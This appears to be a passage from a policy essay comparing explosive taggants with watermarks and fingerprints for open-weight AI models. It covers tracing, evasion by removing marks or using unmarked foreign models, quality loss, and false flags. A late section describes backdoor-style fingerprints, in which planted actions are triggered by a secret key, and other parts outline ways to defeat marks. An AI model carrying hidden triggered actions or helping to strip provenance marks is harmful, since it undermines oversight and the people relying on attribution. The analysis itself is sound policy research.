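OTA's ways of shortening a list of gunpowder buyers do not carry over well to a list of people who downloaded a model. The quantity someone bought is a clue because a bomber uses up explosive, but a fraudster can write one letter or a million with a single download. The download date does not help much either, since anyone who downloaded the model before the crime could have used it.

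Gated access is stricter: people must apply for the weights, identify themselves and accept conditions. This can make the recorded names more reliable, especially if the developer checks identity documents instead of accepting any email address. Swiss explosives law screens buyers even more thoroughly. Besides the course and examination, they need a police certificate and a local purchasing licence, which depends on an inspection of their storage. But if all approved applicants receive identical weights, a mark still matches all of them.

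Download logs and access gates also record only the first transfer. A permissive licence lets recipients pass the weights on without recording who receives them. Meta offered its first LLaMA model in February 2023 only to researchers who applied, but within about a week someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download. Meta's list of applicants could not include the people who downloaded that copy. The owner of stolen dynamite can see that it is missing, and Swiss law requires them to report the theft, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so its owner may never find out.

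### Showing that one model came from another

Investigators sometimes have a suspect model as well as its output, for example when someone has posted the model for download or sells access to it. A model fingerprint can then help establish which release the model came from. *EverTracer* (2025) describes a fingerprint based on membership inference, a way of testing whether a model saw particular data during training. The developer trains the model on selected data and later examines the probabilities that a suspect model assigns to the same data. If those probabilities vary as they would for memorised data, the suspect model probably descends from the marked one.

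This test needs the suspect model's probabilities, and some commercial services return only text. *EverTracer* calls this stricter, text-only setting an open challenge. It tests pruned and merged models but acknowledges that these tests cover a limited range of cases, and it leaves a fingerprint-erasing technique designed by others to future work.

A developer needs the suspect model's weights to check for the hidden numerical mark that Guo and colleagues designed. If someone has shuffled the entries in the table that turns tokens into numbers, the developer first restores their order by comparing the table with the original.

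Guo and colleagues found the mark in every copy of Llama 3 8B, Phi-3 4B and Gemma 2B, both unmodified and compressed to 8 bits. Compression to 4 bits lowered the detection rate only for Gemma, to 84%, and only in the version of the scheme that gives each user a separate mark. They then fine-tuned the models on three datasets, using up to 100,000 examples from the largest. For most marked rows, the true key still ranked in the top 20% when compared with random keys.

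Someone could add a second mark to a marked model and claim the model as their own. Guo and colleagues would settle the dispute by asking who can produce both an unmarked original and a copy with only one mark. A rival who started from the marked model should not be able to produce both.

Evidence that one model derives from another can lead to a person when the derived model has a public owner. If a company sells access to a stripped version of an open-weight model, a fingerprint could show the original developer that the version derives from its model. Under SB 1000, the developer would then know of an identifiable licensee and have to act. But the developer would get the name from the company's website or platform account, not from the fingerprint. A model that someone runs privately has no such link to its user.

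### A different mark for each recipient

Proving which model someone used does not show whose copy it was. *ZK-Trace* (2026), a scheme for models that several organisations train together, points out that tracing a recipient requires an identifier in each copy. It gives the example of FedZKP, an earlier system that combines information from all the participants into one group watermark, which can prove ownership of the model but cannot show which participant leaked it.

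The identifier has to be long enough to give each recipient a different code. Each additional bit doubles the number of codes, so a million recipients need at least 20 bits, which give 1,048,576 codes, while 19 bits give only 524,288. But with a million recipients and 20 bits, nearly every code belongs to someone, so a single misread bit will usually point to the wrong person. A practical identifier needs extra bits to handle errors, and still more to handle recipients who combine their copies.

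In *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave each copy of an image generator a 48-bit code. They added a small module to the decoder, the part of the model that produces the final picture. Two small networks turn a recipient's code into settings for that module, and the developer trains everything together so that each picture carries the code. The developer can then make a new copy by changing the settings, without retraining the model. An investigator can read the code from a picture alone, whereas the scheme by Guo and colleagues requires the model's weights.

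The detector read about 99.5% of the bits correctly. Fei and colleagues counted a match when at least 41 of the 48 bits agreed, and they attributed nearly every picture to the right copy among 10,000.

False matches would be more likely with a million recipients. If an unmarked picture produces random bits, it will match any particular code on at least 41 bits about three times in ten million. The chance that it matches somebody's code is about 0.3% with 10,000 codes in circulation and about 27% with a million. Requiring 45 matching bits would reduce the 27% to less than 0.01%, but a marked picture could then be traced only if the detector misread no more than three bits. After the model had been fine-tuned for 10,000 steps, the detector still read a little over 90% of the bits correctly, or roughly 43 of 48, so the stricter rule would miss many pictures from altered copies. A longer code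 would allow more misread bits without making false matches more likely, provided that the pictures could carry it.

Recipients can also combine their copies. Fei and colleagues averaged the weights of two marked copies, which did not reduce image quality with most of the methods they tested. Two random codes agree on about half their bits, and the averaged model keeps those. On the rest, the detector does little better than chance. The result matches each participant's code on about 75% of the bits, well short of the 41 bits required. With the threshold set to allow one false match in 10,000, the share of pictures the detector linked to a participant fell to 41–53%, depending on the method.

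Their defence is to make the combined copy useless. Before issuing a copy, the developer shuffles the numbers inside the module, rescales them and reverses some of their signs, in a pattern specific to the recipient. These changes cancel out when the copy runs on its own but not when someone averages it with another. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, the averaged model's score worsened from about 24 to 80. The defence does not identify the people who combined their copies. It also does not protect against someone who replaces the whole decoder with a compatible unmarked one, which should be easy if the developer has ever published one.

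Guo and colleagues mark a language model separately for each user. They also vary which rows carry the mark and add noise elsewhere in the table, so that users who compare copies cannot easily find the marks. To trace a leaked copy, the developer tries every user's key. If the correct key passes on 80% of the rows and a wrong one on 20%, the chance that the copy matches any wrong user among 100,000 is 0.007%. The chance is 0.2% for Gemma, whose marks survived less well.

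These results come from a formula that treats the rows as independent, not from a trial with 100,000 copies. For a million users, the same formula gives a 0.07% chance of a wrong match under the more favourable assumptions. Guo and colleagues also averaged the copies of up to eight users. With one setting for Llama 3 8B, they could still detect all eight, but the number detected varied with the settings.

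Distinguishing recipients is harder with a text watermark. If a developer gave each of a million copies its own key for favouring tokens, a detector with a 1% false positive rate per key would wrongly match a text to about 10,000 people. Limiting false matches to one text in a hundred would require an error rate of about one in 100 million per key, which raises the required z-score from 2.33 to about 5.6. If favoured tokens make up half of ordinary text and 60% of the model's output, the expected score reaches 2.33 after about 136 tokens but 5.6 only after about 790. The developer would also have to train a separate watermark into every copy.

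Individual marks are poorly suited to public downloads. A hosting platform normally serves everyone the same file, and users can confirm that nobody has tampered with it by checking it against a published checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents. Individually marked copies would all have different checksums, so users could no longer check them against a single published one.

These marks work best in licensed distribution, the setting for which both teams designed their schemes. When a confidential model leaks, the first recipient is the customer who leaked it, or at least the one whose security failed. In a fraud investigation, the first recipient may be a university or a hobbyist who lawfully shared the weights years earlier. A mark is therefore much more likely to lead to the person responsible for a licence breach than for a crime committed with open weights.

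### Objections to keeping the names

Almost everyone on any list of recipients will have done nothing wrong. That is true of gunpowder buyers too, but a model's users include people who want to ask about an illness or draft a complaint about their employer without telling anyone. Running a model at home lets them do this privately. A download record would not reveal what they asked or wrote, but it would show who had the model, and a hacker or a government could obtain it.

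Individual marks in pictures are more intrusive. If an anonymous cartoonist used a model that marked its pictures this way, every drawing she made with it would carry her code. Anyone with the detector could link the drawings to one another, and anyone who also had the register of codes could name her. A mistaken match might cause trouble for someone who had never seen the picture. Fei and colleagues warn that a model made by combining marked copies can be traced to someone who took no part in making it.

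The usual reply is that people who buy dangerous things already give up some privacy. Safeguards can also limit the intrusion. The developer could keep the detector and see only code numbers, while a separate body held the names and released one only on a court order. The law could also require the names to be deleted by a set date, and require registration only for models with unusually dangerous abilities.

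Cryptography helps only partly. *ZK-Trace* discusses FedPoP, which lets people prove anonymously that they helped train a model but leaves nothing in the model to trace. Two other systems, FedTracker and DUW, mark each participant's copy but depend on a trusted party to assign the marks. *ZK-Trace* itself combines tracing with credentials that participants can prove they hold without revealing the underlying secret. This can protect the secret, but tracing someone still means identifying them.

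Safeguards of this kind could justify registering a small group of people with access to a hazardous model, since they would resemble licensed blasters. The comparison is weaker for a general-purpose model, which millions of people use to write and make pictures. It is weakest when everyone on the register holds an identical copy, because the register would expose all of them without showing who committed the crime. A developer would have to verify identities and mark every copy separately to identify even the first recipient reliably. It would also have to forbid sharing to make that person answerable for later use, and the model would then no longer be open in the usual sense.

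## Would the people it targets avoid it?

Some offenders will know about a mark and try not to leave one. A bomber could use an explosive that carries no taggant, and a fraudster could strip the mark from a model or choose a model that never had one. The third premise is only that avoidance will not be so easy, or so common, that the mark stops being useful.

### What OTA's experts expected of bombers

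OTA consulted two sets of experts and got opposite predictions. Almost all the explosives specialists, in both government and industry, said that bombers could get around a taggant programme, for example by finding untagged explosives or removing the chips. The manufacturers argued that Congress should assume bombers would use any countermeasure available to them, and added that the bombers most able to do so were also the most dangerous. Police officers and terrorism specialists accepted that the countermeasures existed, but nearly all of them thought that most bombers, including terrorists, would not bother to use them, even when the knowledge and equipment were fairly easy to get.

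OTA mostly sided with the police. It reasoned that bombing attracts people because it is simple and carries little risk of arrest. Most ways of avoiding a taggant would involve a further crime, a greater chance of injury or a less reliable bomb, any of which would put some people off. OTA had no direct evidence for this judgement about the personality of bombers.

The police were also more divided than OTA's interviews suggested. About half of those who answered its questionnaire expected less sophisticated bombers not to react to identification taggants, and almost 40% expected the same of the most sophisticated bombers. Only about 15% of the police chiefs replied, so neither figure is reliable.

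The manufacturers also worried that if bombers switched to untagged products, officials would respond by tagging more products, at ever greater cost. OTA gave them some reason to think so when it wrote that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms would need to change its plan if debris showed that bombers were often using untagged explosives.

### Four kinds of bomber

How many bombers would adapt depends on who they are. OTA used FBI data for 1974 to 1978 to divide them into four groups.

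| Group | Share of bombings | Ability to adapt | What OTA expected from identification taggants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists | 12% | High for some groups, low for others | Little help against the most capable, if they used countermeasures |
| Other criminals | 11% | Moderate to high | Little help against professionals, if they used countermeasures |
| Mentally disturbed people | 38% | Low to moderate | Particularly effective |
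| Vandals and experimenters | 39% | Low to moderate | Little effect, because minor damage rarely leads to a full investigation |

These shares are rough because police established a motive for only 23% of the bombings reported to the bureau in 1977 and 38% in 1978, and OTA assumed that the unexplained bombings had the same mix. Some terrorist groups claim responsibility for their attacks, which makes those attacks easier to classify, so terrorists' true share may be lower.

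Separatist terrorists and the more professional criminals committed almost 40% of what OTA called catastrophic bombings, those that caused casualties or serious damage. The manufacturers were therefore right that the people best able to avoid taggants did a disproportionate amount of harm. But other people committed about 60% of the catastrophic bombings, and they included the mentally disturbed bombers against whom OTA expected taggants to work best.

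### Evidence from airports and from Switzerland

OTA supported its view with a comparison to airport screening. In the four years before the United States fully introduced screening, hijackers seized an average of 27 flights a year out of American airports. They seized one in 1973 and about four a year after that. Screeners found thousands of weapons annually, and people abandoned hundreds more near the gates. OTA knew that someone could in principle smuggle a weapon past the machines, but it found few or no hijackings in which anyone had.

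This shows that offenders don't always use a countermeasure that an expert can think of. It is weaker evidence about identification taggants, because every passenger had to pass through the checkpoint, whereas a bomber could choose an explosive the rule did not cover. Screening also stopped people before they could commit the crime, and OTA considered it the closest parallel to detection taggants. Other measures probably contributed to the fall in hijackings, including armed marshals on flights and other countries becoming less welcoming to hijackers.

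Switzerland provides a more direct test. Investigators recovered chips from 63 of its 254 bombings between 1984 and 1994, several years after the rule began. If those chips came from the bombs, about a quarter of the bombings involved tagged explosives. The bombers may not have known about the chips, or may not have cared. Nobody knows how many of the other 191 bombings were by people avoiding taggants, because investigators may have missed the chips in some of them.

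### The explosives that a rule leaves out

Bombers can also avoid a taggant without trying, if the explosive they would have used anyway is exempt. OTA estimated that 570 bombings of substantial targets in the United States in 1978 used a filler that makers would have had to tag. Cap-sensitive explosives filled 270 of the bombs. Black or smokeless powder filled the other 300, which caused 7 of the 14 deaths and 42 of the 68 injuries. Congress later excluded those powders from the 1996 study, probably for political reasons.

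Leaving gunpowder untagged would lose more cases than the evasion OTA's experts were arguing about. Terrorists and other criminals together committed 23% of bombings. If they used the same fillers as other bombers and then all switched to something untagged, the programme would lose about 131 of its 570 cases. Leaving out gunpowder would lose 300 even if no bomber changed explosives. Some bombers would also switch, because OTA found that they generally use whatever explosive is easiest to get. It said criminals could shift to gunpowder rather easily if makers tagged only high explosives.

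Bombers can also make their own explosives. OTA looked at Britain, Ireland and West Germany, which controlled commercial explosives far more strictly than the United States. In Britain and Ireland, soldiers or police kept custody of the explosives and supervised their use. West Germany relied on permits and close surveillance of suspects. About 85% of the explosives in West German bombings were homemade, as were the explosives in most British and Irish bombings.

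OTA considered these results a partial success. Nearly all the remaining bombers in the three countries were terrorists, so strict control seemed to have stopped the more casual ones. But OTA warned that taggants might eventually leave the United States with a more skilled and better coordinated group of bombers. British officials reported that the IRA was improving its methods almost as fast as the police improved their controls. The comparison probably exaggerates both effects, since a taggant doesn't prevent anyone from buying dynamite.

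Once bombers have stopped using commercial explosives, tagging those explosives achieves little. In 1998 the National Research Council noted that only Switzerland had adopted the taggant chips, although Israel and Northern Ireland had severe bombing problems. It said tagging would have little value in Israel, where the major bombings involved improvised explosives or explosives from states that sponsored terrorism. British officials likewise thought tagging would add little useful information about the major bombings they faced.

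### Removing the mark from a model

Gloaguen and colleagues tested changes that people commonly make for ordinary reasons, such as fine-tuning, not deliberate attempts to remove the mark. Someone trying to remove it should be able to do at least as well as someone who loses it by accident, so the study's figures probably overstate how well the mark would survive a determined user. Removal does take some skill and computing power.

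Most of the risks that OTA expected to discourage bombers don't apply to someone removing a watermark from an open model. A person who tampers with an explosive may be injured, and one who steals explosives may be arrested. If an attempt to remove a watermark fails or damages the model, the user still has the original file and can try again.

One person who removes the mark from a model can also supply everyone else. OTA thought that some kinds of avoidance would become widespread only if bombers built an illegal production and distribution network, which required more cooperation than they had shown. People who alter models already have a legal distribution network. Gloaguen and colleagues pointed to almost 200,000 models on Hugging Face, with more than 200 million downloads, to show how commonly people share and use edited versions. If one expert posts a version without the mark, people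 with no expertise can run it. A hosting platform that learns about that version can delete it, but not the copies that people have already downloaded.

Public detectors that let viewers check a suspicious picture also let someone trying to remove a mark check whether it is gone. According to Morrison Foerster, SB 1000 lets providers reasonably limit access to their verification tools to prevent malicious use. But strict limits would also make the tools less useful to ordinary viewers, and California wants those viewers to have them for free.

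### Unmarked models from other countries

People who want to avoid a mark don't need to remove it if they can use an equally good model without one. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, includes a timeline of the key open-weight releases since 2023. Chinese developers made two of the eight models listed for 2023 and 2024, and nine of the ten for 2025 and 2026. The exception was OpenAI's gpt-oss. Lambert chose the models himself, but his list suggests that a rule binding only American developers would miss most leading open-weight models.

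These models are also close to the best that companies offer as hosted services. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores proprietary models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. If American developers had to mark their models and Chinese developers did not, someone who chose Kimi to avoid the mark would also get a model nearly three months more advanced. Bombers who avoided taggants, by contrast, generally had to accept a less reliable bomb or a greater risk to themselves.

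Other measurements give a similar gap between open and closed models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average gap of about four months from the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla's own estimate, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, is about 4.4 months. The report also reproduces a September 2026 ranking in which the top four models were closed and the next four were open. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do much of the coding and agent work that customers pay Anthropic for.

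A narrow gap between open and closed models strengthens the case for putting some condition on open release. Gloaguen and colleagues warned that if the gap keeps closing, malicious users will be able to get around any watermarked service by generating high-quality text with an open model. But they can likewise get around a marked American model by downloading an unmarked Chinese one.

Governments can regulate foreign products. Switzerland requires taggants in imported explosives as well as its own, and California's law applies to foreign developers and the platforms that host their models. But California's law does not cover text, and a platform that ignores it can keep offering the files, because downloads are much harder for a state to stop than shipments of explosives are for customs officers.

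An international condition would work better, and it might need only a few developers to cooperate. Six companies, five of them Chinese, made the ten models that Lambert listed for 2025 and 2026. China already requires services to label generated content, so it might be open to a rule about weights.

### Models released before a rule

Even a rule that every country adopted would leave existing models unmarked. Old stocks of explosives posed the same problem. OTA reported some evidence that criminal bombers already had a considerable stockpile, which they could enlarge before a taggant programme took effect. But storing explosives is risky, and many packaged products become unreliable within months or a few years, so most of this stock would not have lasted. Gunpowder was the exception because it keeps for decades.

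Model weights do not deteriorate, and people can copy them without limit. An old model becomes less useful only by comparison with newer ones. Mozilla estimates that the length of task the best open models can complete has been doubling every 3.9 months. If that continued, a year after a universal rule took effect the newest marked models could complete tasks about eight times as long as the last unmarked ones could.

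The rule would therefore gradually become more effective against misuse that needs the latest abilities, such as long, complicated hacking operations, though people might fine-tune old models to improve them. It would do almost nothing about misuse that existing models already handle well, such as writing convincing fake letters from a bank, because those models will still be able to do it in ten years.

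California's hosting rule could make some older models harder to find once it takes effect in January. The ban depends on what the platform offers, not on when the developer released it, so it appears to cover old image models as well as new ones. The ban won't affect copies people have already saved.

### Whether a rule would catch careless users

Supporters of marking can accept that skilled users will avoid it and still argue that most offenders lack the skill or are too careless to use it. OTA took much the same view of bombers, and the Swiss figures give it some support.

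For models, the first difficulty is a lack of evidence about who the careless users are, because there appears to be no breakdown of people who misuse open-weight models comparable to OTA's four groups of bombers. The closest evidence is about websites and apps that make fake nudes, some of them built on open models. Most of their many visitors probably know little about AI models, but the operator chooses the model, so one operator with some expertise can supply unmarked pictures to many people who have none.

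An operator is easier to find than a private user. A public website has a domain name and usually a way of taking payment. California law also separately requires the operator of an image generator to mark its pictures. If it fails to, the authorities can act against it directly, and they don't need a mark in the original weights to discover that the pictures are unmarked.

The users most likely to leave a watermark in their output are those who run a popular model unmodified on their own computer, for instance to fake a photograph of a classmate or fill a shopping site with invented reviews. If the watermark is durable, a school or website with the detector could recognise the output as AI-generated, which would be useful even if nobody could identify the user.

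Marking would work only if careless users happened to choose a marked model. In Switzerland, anyone who bought or stole an ordinary commercial explosive was likely to get one with taggant chips in it. American bombers in the 1970s would often have avoided taggants by accident if gunpowder had been exempt. People who download AI models today are closer to the American case, because they tend to take popular or highly ranked models, whose developers do not appear to mark them. A national rule would change this only for models that its regulators could reach, so a user who had never heard of watermarks could still download an unmarked model because it was the best one available.

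## Does marking harm the product?

The fourth premise is that marking does not seriously degrade a product or make it dangerous. If marking made models worse, people who download the best one available would have another reason to avoid marked ones. Explosives makers had a more serious fear, that adding taggants might make their product explode in the factory.

### Tests on tagged explosives

When engineers change an explosive's recipe, they especially check its sensitivity, which is how easily a knock, friction or a spark sets it off, and its stability, which is how well it resists decomposing in heat or storage. Laboratories typically test sensitivity by dropping a weight from different heights onto a tenth of a gram or less of the explosive, and stability by heating a sample for hours and measuring the gas that comes off. OTA reviewed several hundred tests, most of which compared the same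 explosive with and without taggants.

The standard 3M chip did not make any explosive more sensitive, but harder particles did, including uncoated Westinghouse ceramics and tougher versions of the 3M chip.

The stability tests found no problem with dynamites, gels, slurries or emulsions, apart from one unclear result. The dynamite Power Primer became noticeably less stable after two months at 40 °C with chips in it, but nobody had stored an untagged sample for comparison. Black powder passed its impact and friction tests, but no one had tested its stability. OTA presumed that the chips were compatible with all these products but still wanted a full test programme before routine tagging.

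The chips did react with two other products. The first was Herco, a smokeless powder that Hercules made for people who load their own ammunition. When Hercules heated a half-and-half mixture of powder and chips, two different tests showed a clear loss of stability. A Navy laboratory repeated the tests and got the same result. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory then traced the reaction to the plastic in the body of the chip, or possibly to the catalyst that hardens it. Olin's and DuPont's powders showed no such loss, but OTA thought it highly likely that four other Hercules brands with the same chemistry as Herco would react too.

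The second was Composition B, a booster material made mostly of the explosives TNT and RDX. The manufacturer Goex kept samples hot for 16 hours and looked for bubbles and voids. A tagged sample at 120 °C decomposed more severely than an untagged one at 130 °C. Goex also saw decomposition in two other tagged boosters, but it had not heated untagged samples of those, so the chips may not have been responsible.

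Olin raised a milder concern after firing shotgun powder containing 2 to 20 times the planned dose of chips. At −30 °C, one of 20 shots ignited improperly when Olin used the highest dose and placed all the chips directly over the primer. A round that ignites improperly may not clear the barrel. OTA considered this arrangement quite unrealistic and did not treat the result as evidence of incompatibility.

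### Why the tests used so much taggant

The mixtures that reacted were 50% taggant, a thousand times the planned dose of 0.05%. Testing at such high concentrations was standard practice in the industry, though critics called it unrealistic. The National Research Council gives two reasons for it. An operator's mistake or a manufacturing fault can leave a high concentration of taggant in one place. A high dose also speeds up reactions that might otherwise take years to appear, which matters for ammunition and cast boosters because they can be stored almost indefinitely.

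A reaction at 50% therefore shows that two materials can react, but not that they would react dangerously in a normal product. At least one of the test temperatures was realistic, however. Herco would not normally get as hot as it did in the laboratory, but factories sometimes heat booster material to the temperature at which Composition B decomposed.

The Aerospace Corporation said that nobody had demonstrated either a hazard or compatibility with these two products, while some manufacturers called the chip unsafe until 3M redesigned it. OTA was closer to the manufacturers on what to do next. An explosive has to pass every critical test, so OTA wrote of the two products that "unless demonstrated otherwise, it must be assumed that it is unsafe" to tag them. To overturn that presumption, someone would have had to find a concentration below which the reaction was harmless and show that real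 products would never exceed it.

### The explosion in Arkansas

On 15 July 1979, an explosion and fire at Goex's factory in Camden, Arkansas, caused damage that the company put at $2 million. Workers were melting scrap high explosives for reuse at the time. Goex said that some of the scrap contained 3M's chips and that the start of the explosion resembled the reaction in its booster tests. It concluded that taggants must have been the cause.

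The Aerospace Corporation replied that there was no tagged booster material at the factory that day, and that the amounts Goex described were far too small to start an explosion anyway. OTA could not judge either argument. It did not know whether taggants had been present, and it knew of no experiments on low concentrations of chips in mixtures of TNT and RDX.

The plaintiff in a later lawsuit blamed taggants for the explosion. The defendant denied it, and the parties settled out of court, so no court ruled on the facts. In 1998 the National Research Council still lacked enough information to say whether taggants had been present.

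The case is weak evidence that taggants are dangerous. OTA called it extremely dangerous to heat common booster materials above 120 °C, so the accident could have happened during melting without taggants. The company that blamed the chips also had an obvious interest in doing so. But the laboratory results made its explanation plausible, and a Navy laboratory's preliminary work had found that a half-and-half mixture of chips and TNT reacted at 120 °C. Manufacturers could refuse to melt tagged boosters without being sure that taggants had caused the explosion.

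### The Swiss safety record

Switzerland has the longest record of everyday use. By 1998 its manufacturers had been adding chips to dynamites, ammonium nitrate explosives and plasticised PETN, another high explosive, for 18 years. The National Research Council reported no incidents and knew of no effect on the explosives' performance. *Identification*, a chapter of the Council's study of gunpowders, reports that Swiss black powder for blasting was also made with the chips for almost 20 years without incident.

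This is good evidence for the products it covers, but they do not include the two that caused concern. Nobody had used the chips in making smokeless powder, and the National Research Council did not list TNT boosters among the tagged Swiss products. The range of products was also narrow. According to the Council, one of the three Swiss manufacturers made only ammonium nitrate explosives.

The Swiss record also covers too little explosive to rule out, on its own, an accident rate that would matter in the United States. Swiss makers had tagged a little over 50,000 tons in 12 years. If taggants caused one accident in every 17,000 tons, on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 50,000 tons. The United States used about 150,000 tons of cap-sensitive explosives a year at the time of OTA's study, so the same rate there would mean eight or nine accidents a year. Nothing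 suggests that the true rate was close to that high, and the laboratory tests suggest it was not.

### Chips in stone and concrete

Taggants might also damage the materials miners produce with explosives. The chips are designed to survive the blast, so some stay in the broken rock, and the National Research Council believed they persist indefinitely.

Very small impurities can ruin some minerals. Copper from detonator wires, for instance, can make talc unsuitable for porcelain tiles. The taggant chip has an iron layer, and nobody knew whether it would have a similar effect. The semiconductor maker Intel and a glass-packaging trade association were among those that submitted written testimony on contamination. Concrete makers only wash their crushed stone, and plastic tubing from blasting systems was already floating to the surface while workers tried to smooth the concrete.

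Washing, melting or other processing might remove the chips, but only tests on real products could show whether they do. Neither programme had provided such tests, because Switzerland has no mining industry and no American mine had used tagged explosives for long enough in the 1970s pilot.

Contamination could also mislead the police. If chips survived in gypsum used to make wallboard, investigators might find them in the rubble of a bombed building and trace explosives that had nothing to do with the crime. The National Research Council expected this to be less of a problem if only packaged explosives carried taggants, because the quantities would be much smaller.

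### What a watermark does to a model's writing

The closest counterpart for models is a loss of quality. A model-level watermark pushes the model towards favoured tokens, so it sometimes picks a worse word.

Researchers often measure this with perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts the text. A perplexity of 4 means the second model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower is usually better. *OpenMarkX* gives results for Llama 3 8B without a watermark, with one trained in by imitation, and with its own method, OpenMark.

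| Measure | Unmarked | Imitated watermark | OpenMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 3.6 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Choosing a plausible ending (HellaSwag) | 76.07% | 75.83% | 75.94% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 57.08% | 56.83% | 57.05% |
| Exam mathematics (AGIEval-Math) | 29.63% | 28.77% | 29.20% |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 75.83% | 75.82% | 75.82% |

The text became noticeably less predictable, but the scores hardly changed. OpenMark's largest loss was 0.43 percentage points. Bakshi and colleagues found much the same with OpenStamp, where a marked Llama 2's accuracy on three benchmarks was statistically indistinguishable from the original's. They also cite earlier research showing that perplexity does not reliably predict how much a watermark harms task performance, so both need to be measured.

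These results are reassuring but limited. In most of the benchmarks, a model chooses among given answers, which is an easier test for a watermark than writing a long contract or a program. The models are also small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

In *OpenMarkX*, the marked agent's accuracy on tasks was 8.4% lower relative to the unmarked version, so for every 100 tasks the original completed correctly, the marked one would complete about 92. The drop may come from small errors accumulating from one step to the next, though the experiment did not test that explanation. The medical model lost no accuracy, and the standard quality score for images worsened by 4.6%.

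Developers can reduce the damage by weakening the watermark, but this makes it harder to detect. When *OpenMarkX* doubled the strength of one imitated watermark, the chance that its detector would score a marked text above an unmarked one rose from 84% to 99%, while perplexity rose from 4.1 to 5.0. A law that requires robust marks may therefore require some loss of quality. Fine-tuning can reverse the loss, but only by removing much of the mark. After 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the perplexity of OpenMark's model was back to 3.6.

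Failure is less severe for a marked model than for a marked explosive, because a model that writes slightly worse does not kill the people who make it. Its developer can test the finished model at the watermark's actual strength, as often as necessary, and discard a bad version. The tests do not need to use an exaggerated strength to guard against later injuries. The harm could still be serious if a marked model gave worse medical advice, but the same kind of testing should reveal that before release.

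After release, users compress and fine-tune models in ways the developer did not test. When the researchers pruned half of OpenMark's weights, its perplexity rose from 4.2 to between 6.2 and 8.0, depending on the pruning method. Their table has no unmarked model pruned in the same way, so we cannot tell how much of the rise, if any, the watermark caused. Goex's tests on two of its boosters also lacked an unmarked comparison.

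### Hidden behaviour as a fingerprint

Some fingerprints are riskier than a preference for certain words. *OpenMarkX* mentions ActHook, a method that marks the recorded examples used to train agents by planting actions that a secret key triggers. The owner of the examples could give the key to a suspect agent. If the agent carried out the planted action, its developer had probably trained it on those examples.

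Security researchers call a hidden behaviour with a secret trigger a backdoor. Whether a fingerprint of this kind is harmful depends on the action it triggers. An extra line in a log file would do no damage, but an agent with access to email or payments should not have any unexplained commands. Anyone who discovered the trigger could set off the action at will. An outside reviewer who found the trigger but did not know its purpose could not easily tell a fingerprint from sabotage. If the law required such fingerprints, hidden triggers would become normal and real sabotage would be harder to spot.

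This concern is based on how the method works, not on any measured accident, and it applies only to some marks. For example, the hidden numerical relationship that Guo and colleagues put in a model's weights does not make the model respond to a new command. Taggant chips are also meant to be inert, but with Herco the chip turned out not to be. A planted action is active by design, so there is a good case for testing such methods more strictly or leaving them out of any requirement.

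### People wrongly flagged

A watermark can also harm people who never used the model, because a detector will sometimes find the mark in text that a person wrote unaided. OpenMark's detector, set to a 1% error rate, flagged 1.06% of human web texts. If a university checked 10,000 honest essays and that rate held, the detector would wrongly flag about 106 of them. The students might face a disciplinary hearing, and they would struggle to defend themselves because the developer keeps the detector secret, so they could not repeat the test.

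A stricter threshold, with an error rate of 0.1%, would reduce the number of wrongly flagged essays to about ten. Bakshi and colleagues also report results at this rate, and they point to the serious harm that false positives do in plagiarism cases. OpenStamp's detector still recognised at least 99% of marked text when the model continued scientific papers or books. But the model in that test had not been modified, and the detector has no fixed error rate. A university that relied on a threshold set for news articles could not know in advance how many chemistry reports it would wrongly flag.

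A universal marking rule would make this problem worse, because a university would have to run every marked model's detector on each essay. If 50 detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a human-written essay is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. To keep the combined rate at 1%, each detector could wrongly flag only about one human text in 5,000.

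Watermarks might also spread, as chips could spread through wallboard. If a second developer trained on web pages containing a lot of marked output, its model might pick up a faint version of the mark. A detector could then attribute that model's text to the wrong company. Developers using the imitation method deliberately train on marked text, and it is unclear whether the smaller share on the open web would be enough to transfer the mark.

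Wrongly flagging a student does less harm than an explosion, but it may happen much more often. The harm also depends on what people do with the result. A social network that adds a small label to a wrongly flagged post does less damage than a university that expels a wrongly flagged student.

### Who has to prove safety

The American debate over taggants was partly about who had the burden of proof on safety. Explosives makers normally assume that a new ingredient is unsafe until it passes their tests, so whoever wants to change a recipe has to show that the change is safe. OTA applied the same rule to taggants, although the government wanted this change and the makers did not.

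The NRA's *Taggants And Gun Powders* (1999) quotes the conditions Congress set in 1996 for a government study of taggants. The study had to establish, among other things, that taggants "will not pose a risk to human life and safety" and would not substantially impair explosives for lawful use. The National Research Council's criteria for an ideal gunpowder taggant were stricter and called for no real or perceived risk. The Council acknowledged that no taggant could meet this ideal, and that a serious rise in bombings might justify concessions.

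There are good reasons to make the supporters of a mandate prove that it is safe. A manufacturer that doubts an ingredient can normally leave it out, but a mandate removes that choice. Its workers would be in the most danger, and the company might be sued. Repealing the mandate later would not undo the harm from an explosion.

The opposing argument is that this burden can be impossible to meet. No number of tests can prove that nothing will ever go wrong, and the companies best placed to do the testing opposed taggants. OTA wanted manufacturers to do much of the work, but Hercules stopped testing after the reaction with Herco. Congress then ended the government's research too. If taggants would have helped, bombing victims would be harmed by the delay.

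Missing proof of safety can also be mistaken for proof of danger. In 1998 the National Research Council found that nobody had fully tested a tagging system for all types of gunpowder, but that Swiss blasting powder and the dyed grains in some American powders showed that tagging was feasible for some products. The NRA summarised this as a finding that no technically feasible taggant system existed for the powders.

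The fairest approach would have been to decide product by product, because the results for one product did not settle the question for the others. Dynamite had passed its tests and had a growing record in Switzerland, which justified at least a larger trial. Herco and Composition B had failed a critical test, and the makers were right to refuse to tag them until someone explained the reaction.

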